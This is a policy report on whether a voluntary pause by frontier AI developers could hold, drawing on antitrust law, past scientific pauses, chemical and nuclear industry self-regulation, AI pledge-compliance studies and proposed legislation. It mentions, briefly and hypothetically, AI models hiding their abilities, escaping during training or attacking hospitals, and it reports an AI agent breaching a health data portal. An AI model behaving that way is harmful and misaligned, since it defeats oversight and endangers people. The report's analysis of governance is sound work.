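Protection under American law wouldn't exempt companies that sell their models in Europe from EU competition law. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". This wording describes a joint pause even more directly than the Sherman Act does. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover.

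Rivals that agree to hold back technology can break EU competition law even if they don't fix prices. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Unlike a pause, which is meant to make products safer, that agreement made them dirtier.

Article 101 also exempts agreements that meet four conditions. The agreement must improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress. Consumers must receive a fair share of the benefit. The restrictions must be indispensable, and the companies must not be able to eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

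Developers could argue that safe AI is a form of technical progress and that users benefit from it. A short pause with a definite trigger would be more likely to qualify as indispensable than an open-ended slowdown. The last condition is harder to meet, because a pause works best when every frontier developer joins, which is also when it removes the most competition. Developers could answer that they would continue to compete through their existing models.

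If the exception didn't apply, Article 101 would make the agreement void. A developer that broke the pause could then argue that it owed its rivals nothing, and the $5 billion in escrow would no longer deter it.

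## Have voluntary pauses and industry pledges held in the past?

If a court wouldn't enforce a pause, developers would need other reasons to keep to it. Biologists have twice kept a voluntary pause, in 1974 and 2012, but they gave up very little money. Industry pledges have a weaker record. The chemical industry's pledge did not measurably reduce pollution in its first decade, while the US nuclear industry's seems to have worked, probably because insurers and a regulator backed it. AI companies could show that they had done about half of what they promised the White House in 2023.

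### Two pauses by biologists

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to use it to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that can live in the human gut. He held off after colleagues objected.

In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. The scientists were acting on a suspicion, since nobody had fallen ill. Researchers generally complied for about seven months. In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced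 the pause with safety rules. Riskier experiments needed better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them, and the most dangerous experiments remained off limits. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of this research, issued similar rules for the work it funded.

Little money was at stake. No company yet sold anything made with the technique, and Genentech, which built its business on it, was founded only in 1976.

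The second pause concerned H5N1 bird flu, which killed more than 60% of the people known to have caught it in the early 2000s but rarely spread between people. *COVID-19 and the gain of function debates* explains that two laboratories wanted to find the genetic changes that would let it spread among mammals, so that health officials could watch for them. In doing so, they made viruses that spread more easily. According to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*, the US government funded both teams, one led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Tokyo. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* reports that after the teams tried to publish their work, a US advisory board voted unanimously in December 2011 against printing either paper in full, mainly because the details might help someone make a weapon.

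A month later, the lead researchers and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, they agreed not to make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals or experiment with live viruses already shown to spread among ferrets. Other flu research continued. The signatories then extended the pause by almost eight months. At that point, three leading researchers called for a restart because some countries had met the conditions for it and others nearly had. In January 2013, all 39 signatories and one new signatory declared the pause over.

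The sums were again small. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* puts US National Institutes of Health funding for influenza research at $261 million in 2007, and the paused experiments could have used only a fraction of a budget that size. By comparison, Anthropic took in that much about every three days in the first half of 2026.

The biologists also had less reason to cheat than an AI company would. A scientist who secretly carried on would have gained little without publishing, and publishing would have revealed the breach. A company can profit from a secret training run without telling anyone how it made the model. Public funders could also have withdrawn grants from a biologist who ignored the pause.

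The H5N1 pause lasted six times as long as its organisers had announced, partly because governments had to agree to safety conditions before the research could restart. A six-week halt in AI training that overran by the same factor would last more than eight months. This gives some support to executives who worry about open-ended pauses.

### A chemical industry pledge without penalties

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The industry's US trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme of over 100 management practices that every member had to adopt.

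Members promised to keep reducing waste, but they set their own targets and graded their own progress each year. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) notes that a company could meet the waste requirement by using less office paper. The association could expel members for persistently ignoring the programme but had never done so, partly because antitrust law often limits how far rivals can punish one another for breaking a joint agreement.

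King and Lenox tested whether the programme worked anyway. They used data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms, of which 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Plants above a certain size had to report their toxic releases to the government. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of the most toxic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the least toxic. They compared each plant's total with the total expected for a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry. A small paint factory could therefore count as dirty even if a large pesticide factory released much more.

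Members polluted more than comparable non-members when the programme began, and they improved more slowly. After 1990 the rest of the industry improved faster than before, while members continued at about their earlier pace. King and Lenox suspect that some companies used membership to hide poor performance, since it made good and bad performers look alike.

The evidence that members did worse is weaker than the evidence that they did no better. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, the negative effect was no longer statistically significant. This test depends on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss a real effect in either direction.

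*Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, a later study by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, deals better with the possibility that dirtier firms chose to join. It covers 2,735 plants and 1,523 firms from 1988 to 2001, and predicts membership partly from conditions at a firm's other plants. For example, political pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join, but it wouldn't directly reduce pollution at a Dow plant in Louisiana. The study found no reduction in pollution relative to output, which it approximated roughly by the number of employees. In some versions of the analysis, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution was 7–9% higher than it would have been outside the programme, more than the average plant's improvement in a year.

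The association later strengthened the programme. By 2002 it had introduced a mandatory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King writes in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that the association also began checking compliance more generally and designed a system for disciplining members. He says his newer research suggests these changes helped. This is encouraging for a coalition that starts with weak rules, but the stronger rules came more than ten years after the pledge.

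### Why the nuclear operators did better

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island power plant in Pennsylvania. By December, the utilities that ran US reactors had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to police safety at one another's plants. *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter in the report of the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, is the best short account. The commission wanted the oil industry to copy parts of INPO.

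INPO inspected each nuclear site every two years with a team of about 20 people. About a third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. An inspection took five or six weeks, including two on site. INPO then graded the site on a scale from 1 (the best) to 5 (which would trigger a shutdown).

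Once a year, INPO's president met privately with the chief executives of all 26 utilities and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot. The others had good reason to listen, because an accident at one plant could turn the public against every plant.

INPO also had financial pressure behind it. The utilities' mutual insurer used INPO's grades in setting premiums and charged safer plants less. A utility that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and might have lost its cover. No utility had left. As the blogger aashishreddy explains, US law also made each reactor licensee pay extra premiums if the costs of another's major accident exceeded the private insurance, so one operator's carelessness was a direct financial risk to the others.

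The regulator made the biggest difference at the Peach Bottom plant, where INPO's inspectors had been reporting serious problems since 1984, including employees asleep at work. The owner's response didn't satisfy INPO, which could not close the plant by itself, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down. When the owner submitted a plan to restart it, a panel convened by INPO condemned the plan, and several top executives eventually lost their jobs.

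By 2010 the industry had far fewer emergency shutdowns and had cut a collective measure of radiation accidents to a sixth of its 1980s level. It is hard to say how much of this was due to INPO. Every utility joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with, which Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out makes such programmes difficult to evaluate. Government oversight, insurers and experience could all have contributed. The case for INPO therefore rests on incidents like Peach Bottom and on the judgement of people who know the industry. One of them, Nuclear Regulatory Commission chair Ho Nieh, told Camacho (2026) in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that INPO's inspections are far more intrusive than his own agency's.

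INPO now has trouble recruiting newcomers. Camacho reports that only one of the nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. An adviser to one of the others said it was too early to commit fully, because the company didn't yet know how the government would regulate small reactors. Oklo, which Sam Altman supports, said it hoped to join as early as this year.

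### How well have AI companies kept their pledges?

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. These included testing models for dangers, protecting model weights from theft and sharing information about risks, but they did not include a promise to pause. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided these commitments into 30 yes-or-no items. A company got a point for each item that its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had done. Two researchers scored every item separately, agreed about 76% of the time, and settled their disagreements with their colleagues.

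The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, which are the companies that matter most for a pause, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and eleven of them scored zero. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but its scores for individual companies fit the lower figure.) The second-lowest average was 34%, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government, which is a bad sign for any pause that depends on timely warnings.

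These scores could be too low or too high. They could be too low because the companies had mostly not promised to publish evidence, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret. They could be too high because the researchers gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company also did something that worked against it. The researchers also gave full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound to some companies that didn't make any. The scores also don't show what the companies would have done without the pledge. For example, all 16 published what their models can do, but they might have done so anyway because it is good advertising.

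Each company that signed the Seoul commitments of 2024 promised to publish a safety framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 signatories at the time had not published one, including the Chinese developers Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. This is a poor result, because publishing a document is one of the easiest promises for a company to keep.

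*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve existing frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A framework that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%.

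Most of the twelve companies scored close to zero on looking for unknown risks, and all scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Seven scored zero on internal audits. The most important weakness for a pause is probably that most frameworks used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development. It was also unclear who had the final say.

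Stelling and colleagues graded what the frameworks committed companies to do, against a demanding standard. They didn't grade whether companies kept those commitments, so a score of 18% doesn't mean that a company broke 82% of its promises. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that vague commitments leave compliance open to interpretation, and suggests turning each one into specific procedures that a reviewer can check. The scores are also out of date, because Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026.

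### Which of these cases does frontier AI resemble?

The table compares the cases on five features that could help a voluntary agreement hold.

| | Members | Can others see cheating? | Penalties | Losses from another member's accident | State backing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA pause | 11 signatories, addressing a whole field | Yes, when results appear | Disapproval, possible loss of grants | Restrictions on the whole field | Public funders |
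| H5N1 pause | 39 scientists | Yes, when results appear | Disapproval, possible loss of grants | Restrictions on the whole field | Public funders and an advisory board |
| Responsible Care before 2002 | 130 to 160 firms | Pollution yes, other practices mostly no | Expulsion, never used | Damaged reputation | Pollution laws, but no enforcement of the pledge |
| INPO | 26 utilities in 2010 | Yes, through inspections | Dearer insurance, dismissals, shutdown | Damaged reputation and shared bills | A regulator that can close plants |
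| AI pledges of 2023 and 2024 | 16 and 20 companies | Mostly only what companies publish | Bad publicity | Possibly stricter rules | Little |

*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws on aviation and nuclear power to argue that industry safety groups can play an important part in governing AI. Frontier AI has one of the advantages of INPO, the US nuclear industry's safety group, because a handful of companies do most of the work. It is also starting to gain a second, which is access for outside inspectors. METR's researchers at Anthropic can see much of what an INPO inspector would want to see, but there are only six of them, while INPO has 300 staff and about 60 people on loan (Gallier, 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*).

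But INPO's inspections depend on utilities opening their plants to one another's engineers. In *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (2015), former INPO head James Ellis gives several reasons why other industries can't easily do this. Utilities mostly serve separate regions, so they compete less. They also use nearly identical technology and have few secrets to protect. AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their training methods closely, so they are very unlikely to let a rival's engineers inspect them. They have to rely on outside evaluators, who are scarce.

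The safety improvements INPO asked for were also often profitable. INPO estimates that a plant spends roughly $10 million recovering from an emergency shutdown, so a safer plant usually earns more. A developer that pauses gives up revenue that its safety work may never earn back. INPO's record is therefore better evidence that AI companies could share incident reports and inspect safeguards than that they could stop training together.

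Shared losses are also a weaker incentive in AI. After a serious accident at one developer, governments might restrict all of them, but customers might also move to a competitor. AI developers have no arrangement like the nuclear industry's, in which companies share the cost of an accident, to offset a competitor's potential gain. If four developers had to split the cost of a $20 billion accident equally, each would owe $5 billion and so have a reason to watch the other three.

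Responsible Care is the programme whose penalties most resemble those of the AI pledges, which have almost none. AI looks better in one respect, because the companies that joined first tend to score highest, whereas the chemical programme attracted dirtier firms. But the AI scores mostly measure what companies disclose. Researchers could show that chemical firms used Responsible Care as cover because the law required plants to report their pollution in a standard form. If AI companies used a pledge the same way, outsiders would find it harder to notice.

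A pledge can do harm if a government treats it as a reason to regulate less. *Changing Business as Usual* describes a voluntary US programme from 2004 that left large investment banks to assess their own risks. The head of the Securities and Exchange Commission ended it in 2008 and called it "fundamentally flawed", after firms such as Bear Stearns had badly underestimated how much a fall in house prices would hurt them.

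The cases also differ in timing. Both groups of biologists stopped before anyone was hurt, when they had little to lose by stopping. The chemical and nuclear industries organised themselves only after a disaster. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 killed nobody and left the other developers' businesses intact. Nearly five months later, the AI developers had nothing comparable to the institute that the nuclear utilities had nine months after Three Mile Island.

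## What can be done about developers outside the coalition, and is law needed?

The nuclear institute could cover its whole industry because every US utility joined. An AI coalition will almost certainly not include every developer, and an outsider can undo a pause by building the dangerous model itself. The leading American companies have perhaps 6 to 12 months before a Chinese developer catches up, and less before an American rival does. US law could stop the American rival, but it has little power over the Chinese developer.

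### How outsiders undo a pause

American companies that stay out are the most immediate problem, because they are only a few months behind. Google kept releasing models after Demis Hassabis endorsed slower development. According to Freedom Bunker, Google says its newest model, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Google's Logan Kilpatrick had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. If Anthropic and OpenAI had a three-month lead over Google and worked at half speed, Google would catch up in six months.

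Chinese developers are further behind, but their government wants them to catch up. Their models are often cheaper than American ones and by some measures just as capable, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026).

Open-weight models pose a different problem, because anyone can download one, run it unmonitored and retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Many of the best come from China, whose leader, Xi Jinping, promotes the country as a pioneer of open-source AI.

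OpenAI first reported Astra's ability in August 2026. If open-weight models trail the leaders by 6 to 12 months, a model with a similar ability would become free to download between February and August 2027. After that, withholding Astra would do little to stop criminals. A pause would still give software companies time before then to find and repair the flaws that such a model exploits.

### How long would the lead last?

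The figure of 6 to 12 months is Amodei's informed opinion, not a measurement. He says American companies are rarely further ahead of Chinese ones than that. He also has some interest in the figure, because a lead of that size makes pacing look feasible but is still short enough to justify restrictions on China. thezvi thinks the real lead is larger, especially in how far Chinese developers could advance AI on their own. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Comparisons of released models can mislead in either direction, since both sides have models that outsiders haven't seen.

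Let *L* be the coalition's lead in months, *s* its speed and *r* the outsiders' speed, where a speed of 1 is the leaders' normal pace. If *r* is greater than *s*, the outsiders catch up after *L* / (*r* − *s*) months.

If developers outside the coalition keep working at full speed, a six-week halt by the coalition uses up 23% of a six-month lead or 12% of a twelve-month lead. If the coalition instead works at half speed, it uses up a six-month lead in 12 months and a twelve-month lead in 24. In both cases, each extra month for safety work shortens the lead by a month, so the coalition can gain at most 6 to 12 months in total before it loses first place.

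The outsiders' speed matters as much as the size of the lead. The table shows how much of the lead is left in four cases.

| Outsiders | 6-month lead, after a six-week halt | 12-month lead, after a six-week halt | 6-month lead, after a year at half speed | 12-month lead, after a year at half speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep full speed | 4.6 months | 10.6 months | None | 6 months |
| Work at three-quarters speed because they are short of chips | 5.0 months | 11.0 months | 3 months | 9 months |
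| Get half their normal progress from copying | 4.7 months | 10.7 months | 2.2 months | 7.3 months |
| Double their speed by automating research | 3.2 months | 9.2 months | None (lost after 4 months) | None (lost after 8 months) |

The copying case assumes that outsiders learn less from the leaders as the gap narrows, because there is less left to copy. A short halt therefore uses up almost as much of the lead as it would against independent rivals. But when the leaders return to full speed, they regain between 39% and 63% of the loss within a year. During a long slowdown, a developer that depends on copying keeps getting closer but needs its own research to overtake the leaders.

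A chip shortage helps the coalition more. If it held Chinese developers to three-quarters of the normal pace, American companies could work at half speed for 24 to 48 months before losing their lead. They would gain 12 to 24 months for safety work, about the extra "year or two" that Amodei wants for alignment research.

That result is probably too hopeful. If Chinese developers were already that slow, the American lead would grow by three months for every year that American companies worked at full speed, and Amodei's estimate doesn't show that growth. Copying may be making up for the shortage, in which case the coalition would have to restrict copying as well as supply.

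### Slowing the followers

A developer can copy a rival's model through distillation, which means asking the model a very large number of questions and training its own model on the answers. The developer can also steal the rival's weights or the research behind them. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that a memo by Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American frontier AI.

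Outsiders can't distill a model they can't query, so Anthropic's pause in general releases should slow its imitators a little. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*, Anthropic is also using some of its training delay to improve security, and it had found more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. A pause reduces a developer's lead, but using the time to improve security can offset part of that loss by making theft harder.

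In his September essay, Amodei also asked the US government to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China. He wanted action against smuggling and against Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad too, according to Stan (2026) in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened its rules on both chips and rented computing power. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence, that China was ordering few of them while it developed its own, and that China was "probably many years behind" (quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

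Chip controls are much less effective against open-weight models that already exist, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. The controls also make an agreement with China harder to reach. After the November rules, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

### What governments said about slowing down

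Trump sees AI as a contest with China. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters in September, and he wrote that the only safeguard the country needs is a strong and smart president, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. European governments didn't support a halt either, saying it was not an option, according to *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026).

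Chinese officials objected mainly to the restrictions Amodei attached to his plan. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI. The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for containing China. Chen Yixin, a senior security official, accused "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hold back other countries' innovation.

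None of these Chinese statements rejects slower development itself. At his meeting with Trump in Washington later that month, Xi said that AI must remain under human control and that the two countries could cooperate more. But Trump said that the United States would not hold back and that a country so far ahead doesn't share, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Mỹ*.

By November his tone had changed somewhat. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report in which Trump said he and Xi both wanted regulations. The two leaders also agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. That agreement covers how armies use AI, but it does not slow the development of new models.

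### A hotline for incidents

At the September meeting, the U.S. and Chinese governments agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Bessent had proposed it to Vice Premier He Lifeng a few days earlier.

If an American model escaped and attacked Chinese hospitals, Beijing might mistake the accident for a deliberate attack. A quick warning could prevent retaliation. The danger is plausible, since VOA reports that Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

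Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the US and Chinese governments would each first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. They would then need to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other, and to assign technical staff. As of 17 November, they had not said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

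The hotline doesn't require anyone to stop work. The governments could eventually use it to send the notice that starts a joint pause, but each would have to believe the other's warning and be able to make its own developers act on it. For now it resembles the duty to notify in a coalition agreement, but with no auditor to confirm the message.

### What Chinese developers have promised

Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments of 2024 but, like MiniMax and 01.AI, had published no safety framework when researchers checked in 2025.

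In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed a separate set of safety commitments through an industry alliance. They promised to test their models for dangers, protect their systems and data, and be more open about safety. The commitments contain no rule about when to stop. The closest Chinese equivalent to a Western framework comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and the consultancy Concordia AI. In July 2025 they proposed "red lines" that a model must not cross and "yellow lines" that give early warning. Their framework is a useful template for other developers, but it doesn't bind China's leading companies.

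China's government could probably impose a pause faster than the US government could. It already requires many chatbots to pass a security assessment before public release, though the assessment focuses on political and other forbidden content. An American coalition therefore has more to gain from persuading Beijing than from getting promises from individual Chinese companies.

### What existing law can compel

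The three most relevant laws are the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. None of them requires a developer to stop training when a test shows that a model is dangerous.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | European Commission can enforce its rules on general-purpose models since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
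| Main duties | Test models, reduce the most serious risks, secure the models, report serious incidents | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers | Similar to California's, with faster incident reports |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
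| Power to stop a release | Yes | No | No |
| Power to stop training | Doubtful | No | No |

**The EU AI Act** is the strongest of the three. If the Commission has serious and substantiated concerns about a model, Article 93 lets it require the developer to reduce the risk. The Commission can also restrict the model's sale in Europe, or order the developer to withdraw or recall it. These powers cover Chinese companies that offer their models in Europe, and they still apply to a model with published weights if it poses a systemic risk. But a recall can't retrieve copies that people have already downloaded. The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so a company could argue that the Commission has no power over a training run.

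The code of practice that accompanies the Act comes closer to providing for a pause. Its signatories promise to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code in 2025, and Meta refused. Signing is voluntary, and each company sets its own standard for acceptable risk.

**SB 53** could make a pause enforceable indirectly. It requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a developer that promised in its framework to pause and then didn't would break the law. But a developer can change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The fine of up to $1 million is also tiny for a large developer. Anthropic took in that much about every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026. The heavier duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million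 in annual revenue, so a small developer that publishes a powerful open-weight model could escape them.

The version of the **RAISE Act** that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments removed this ban and brought the law closer to California's.

### Are voluntary standards enough?

David Sacks, who dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down on their own, argues that companies already have a strong reason for caution because a damaging cyberattack would expose them to enormous lawsuits. Trump similarly said companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

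This position is stronger than its critics usually admit. Developers understand their models better than any agency does, and they can change a standard in weeks. Amodei concedes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that rules written in 2023 or 2024 might well have missed the most serious risks while adding pointless paperwork. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, shares the worry that rules would shut out new companies and asks who would restrain the officials with the power to switch models off.

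Lawsuits work fairly well when a court can trace the harm and the company can pay for it, but they work badly for a catastrophe. If a company worth $1.4 trillion caused $5 trillion of damage, its owners could lose at most 28% of what everybody else lost. Voluntary standards also fall short because they don't bind companies that decline to adopt them, and those are the companies a coalition needs help with.

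### A legal floor

In June 2026 Amodei proposed regulating frontier models somewhat as the United States regulates aircraft. Independent testers would examine every model above a certain level of computing power for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. The government could block or reverse a release if the risk was unacceptable.

His essay of 30 November goes further and covers work inside the company. Common Dreams summarises its five principles:

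1. Companies assess the risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally.
2. Independent testers examine models, and the government can block unsafe ones.
3. Outside evaluators work inside each company with access close to an employee's.
4. A new frontier model can't immediately help to build more capable successors.
5. Companies must meet safety thresholds before they advance their models further.

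The fifth principle would make a danger-triggered pause law, so domestic rivals would have to obey it too. It would also largely solve the antitrust problem. But how well the law worked would depend on who set the thresholds and who judged whether a company had met them.

For the fourth, Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend considerably, according to Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*. The wait would apply to models significantly more capable than earlier ones. He compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor because it would keep the cycle of AI building AI from running out of control, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's own 14-day version is a small trial of the same idea.

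Suppose a company needs 60 days to build a new model with the help of its latest one. Without a wait, it could do this about six times a year. A 60-day wait would reduce that to three, and a 90-day wait to about 2.4. The slowdown would be smaller in practice, because researchers could keep using older models.

Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, thinks the proposed waits are too short and would still let the industry get dangerously close to full recursive self-improvement. thezvi supports the principles but doubts that risk reports would restrain a company that wanted to game them, since Anthropic already keeps a separate safety framework for California's law.

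Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the research group LawAI, agrees with much of the essay but doubts that Anthropic will act on it. He says the only federal bill its lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft in October. That bill would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only when catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic's position on the next serious bill will be better evidence of whether it will act than the essay is.

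### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until the country had comprehensive federal rules.

Supporters of a full pause reasonably object that measured triggers act too late. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, argue that regulators can't judge models case by case because nobody knows how to reliably determine what a model might do later. They fear that companies would continue just as dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval". The UK institute's result on Astra, which arrived after the model's release, supports their case. If a model can hide its abilities or escape during training, even a test run without delay may come after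 the harm has begun.

A ban wouldn't entirely remove the problem of measurement, because somebody would have to decide when a model surpasses human intellect, and models already do so in some subjects but not in others. The temporary pause would avoid that decision by stopping advanced development in general, but it would also stop work on safe models.

Developers outside the coalition are the larger difficulty. If American companies stopped and Chinese developers continued at full speed, the Americans would lose their lead in 6 to 12 months. A longer ban would need China's agreement or very effective control of chips. Amodei rejects a pause partly for this reason. thezvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone, because his answer would show how much of his objection is about China.

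### The danger of slowing down

Some people think slowing down is the greater danger. Bessent argues that the American lead is the best defence against Chinese models used in cyberattacks. On this view, a coalition that slows down gives up that defence for safety work that might not succeed. If recursive self-improvement works, even a short delay could let a rival take a lead that nobody else can close. Amodei partly agrees, because he thinks a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world.

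There is also a humanitarian case against a halt. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could eventually prevent one death in ten, and a six-week halt delayed that by the same amount of time, about 700,000 people would die who might have lived. Amodei takes this argument seriously because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

But the same figures can justify a pause. With about 8.2 billion people alive, the halt would save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 1 in 12,000. Someone who thinks the risk is 10% could easily believe that six weeks of security work would achieve this. People who think AI can't escape human control, or that the halt would put a more reckless developer in the lead, would disagree.

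Congress is unlikely to settle the disagreement soon. Democrats take control in January 2027, but Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. States can act sooner, unless Congress takes away their power to do so.
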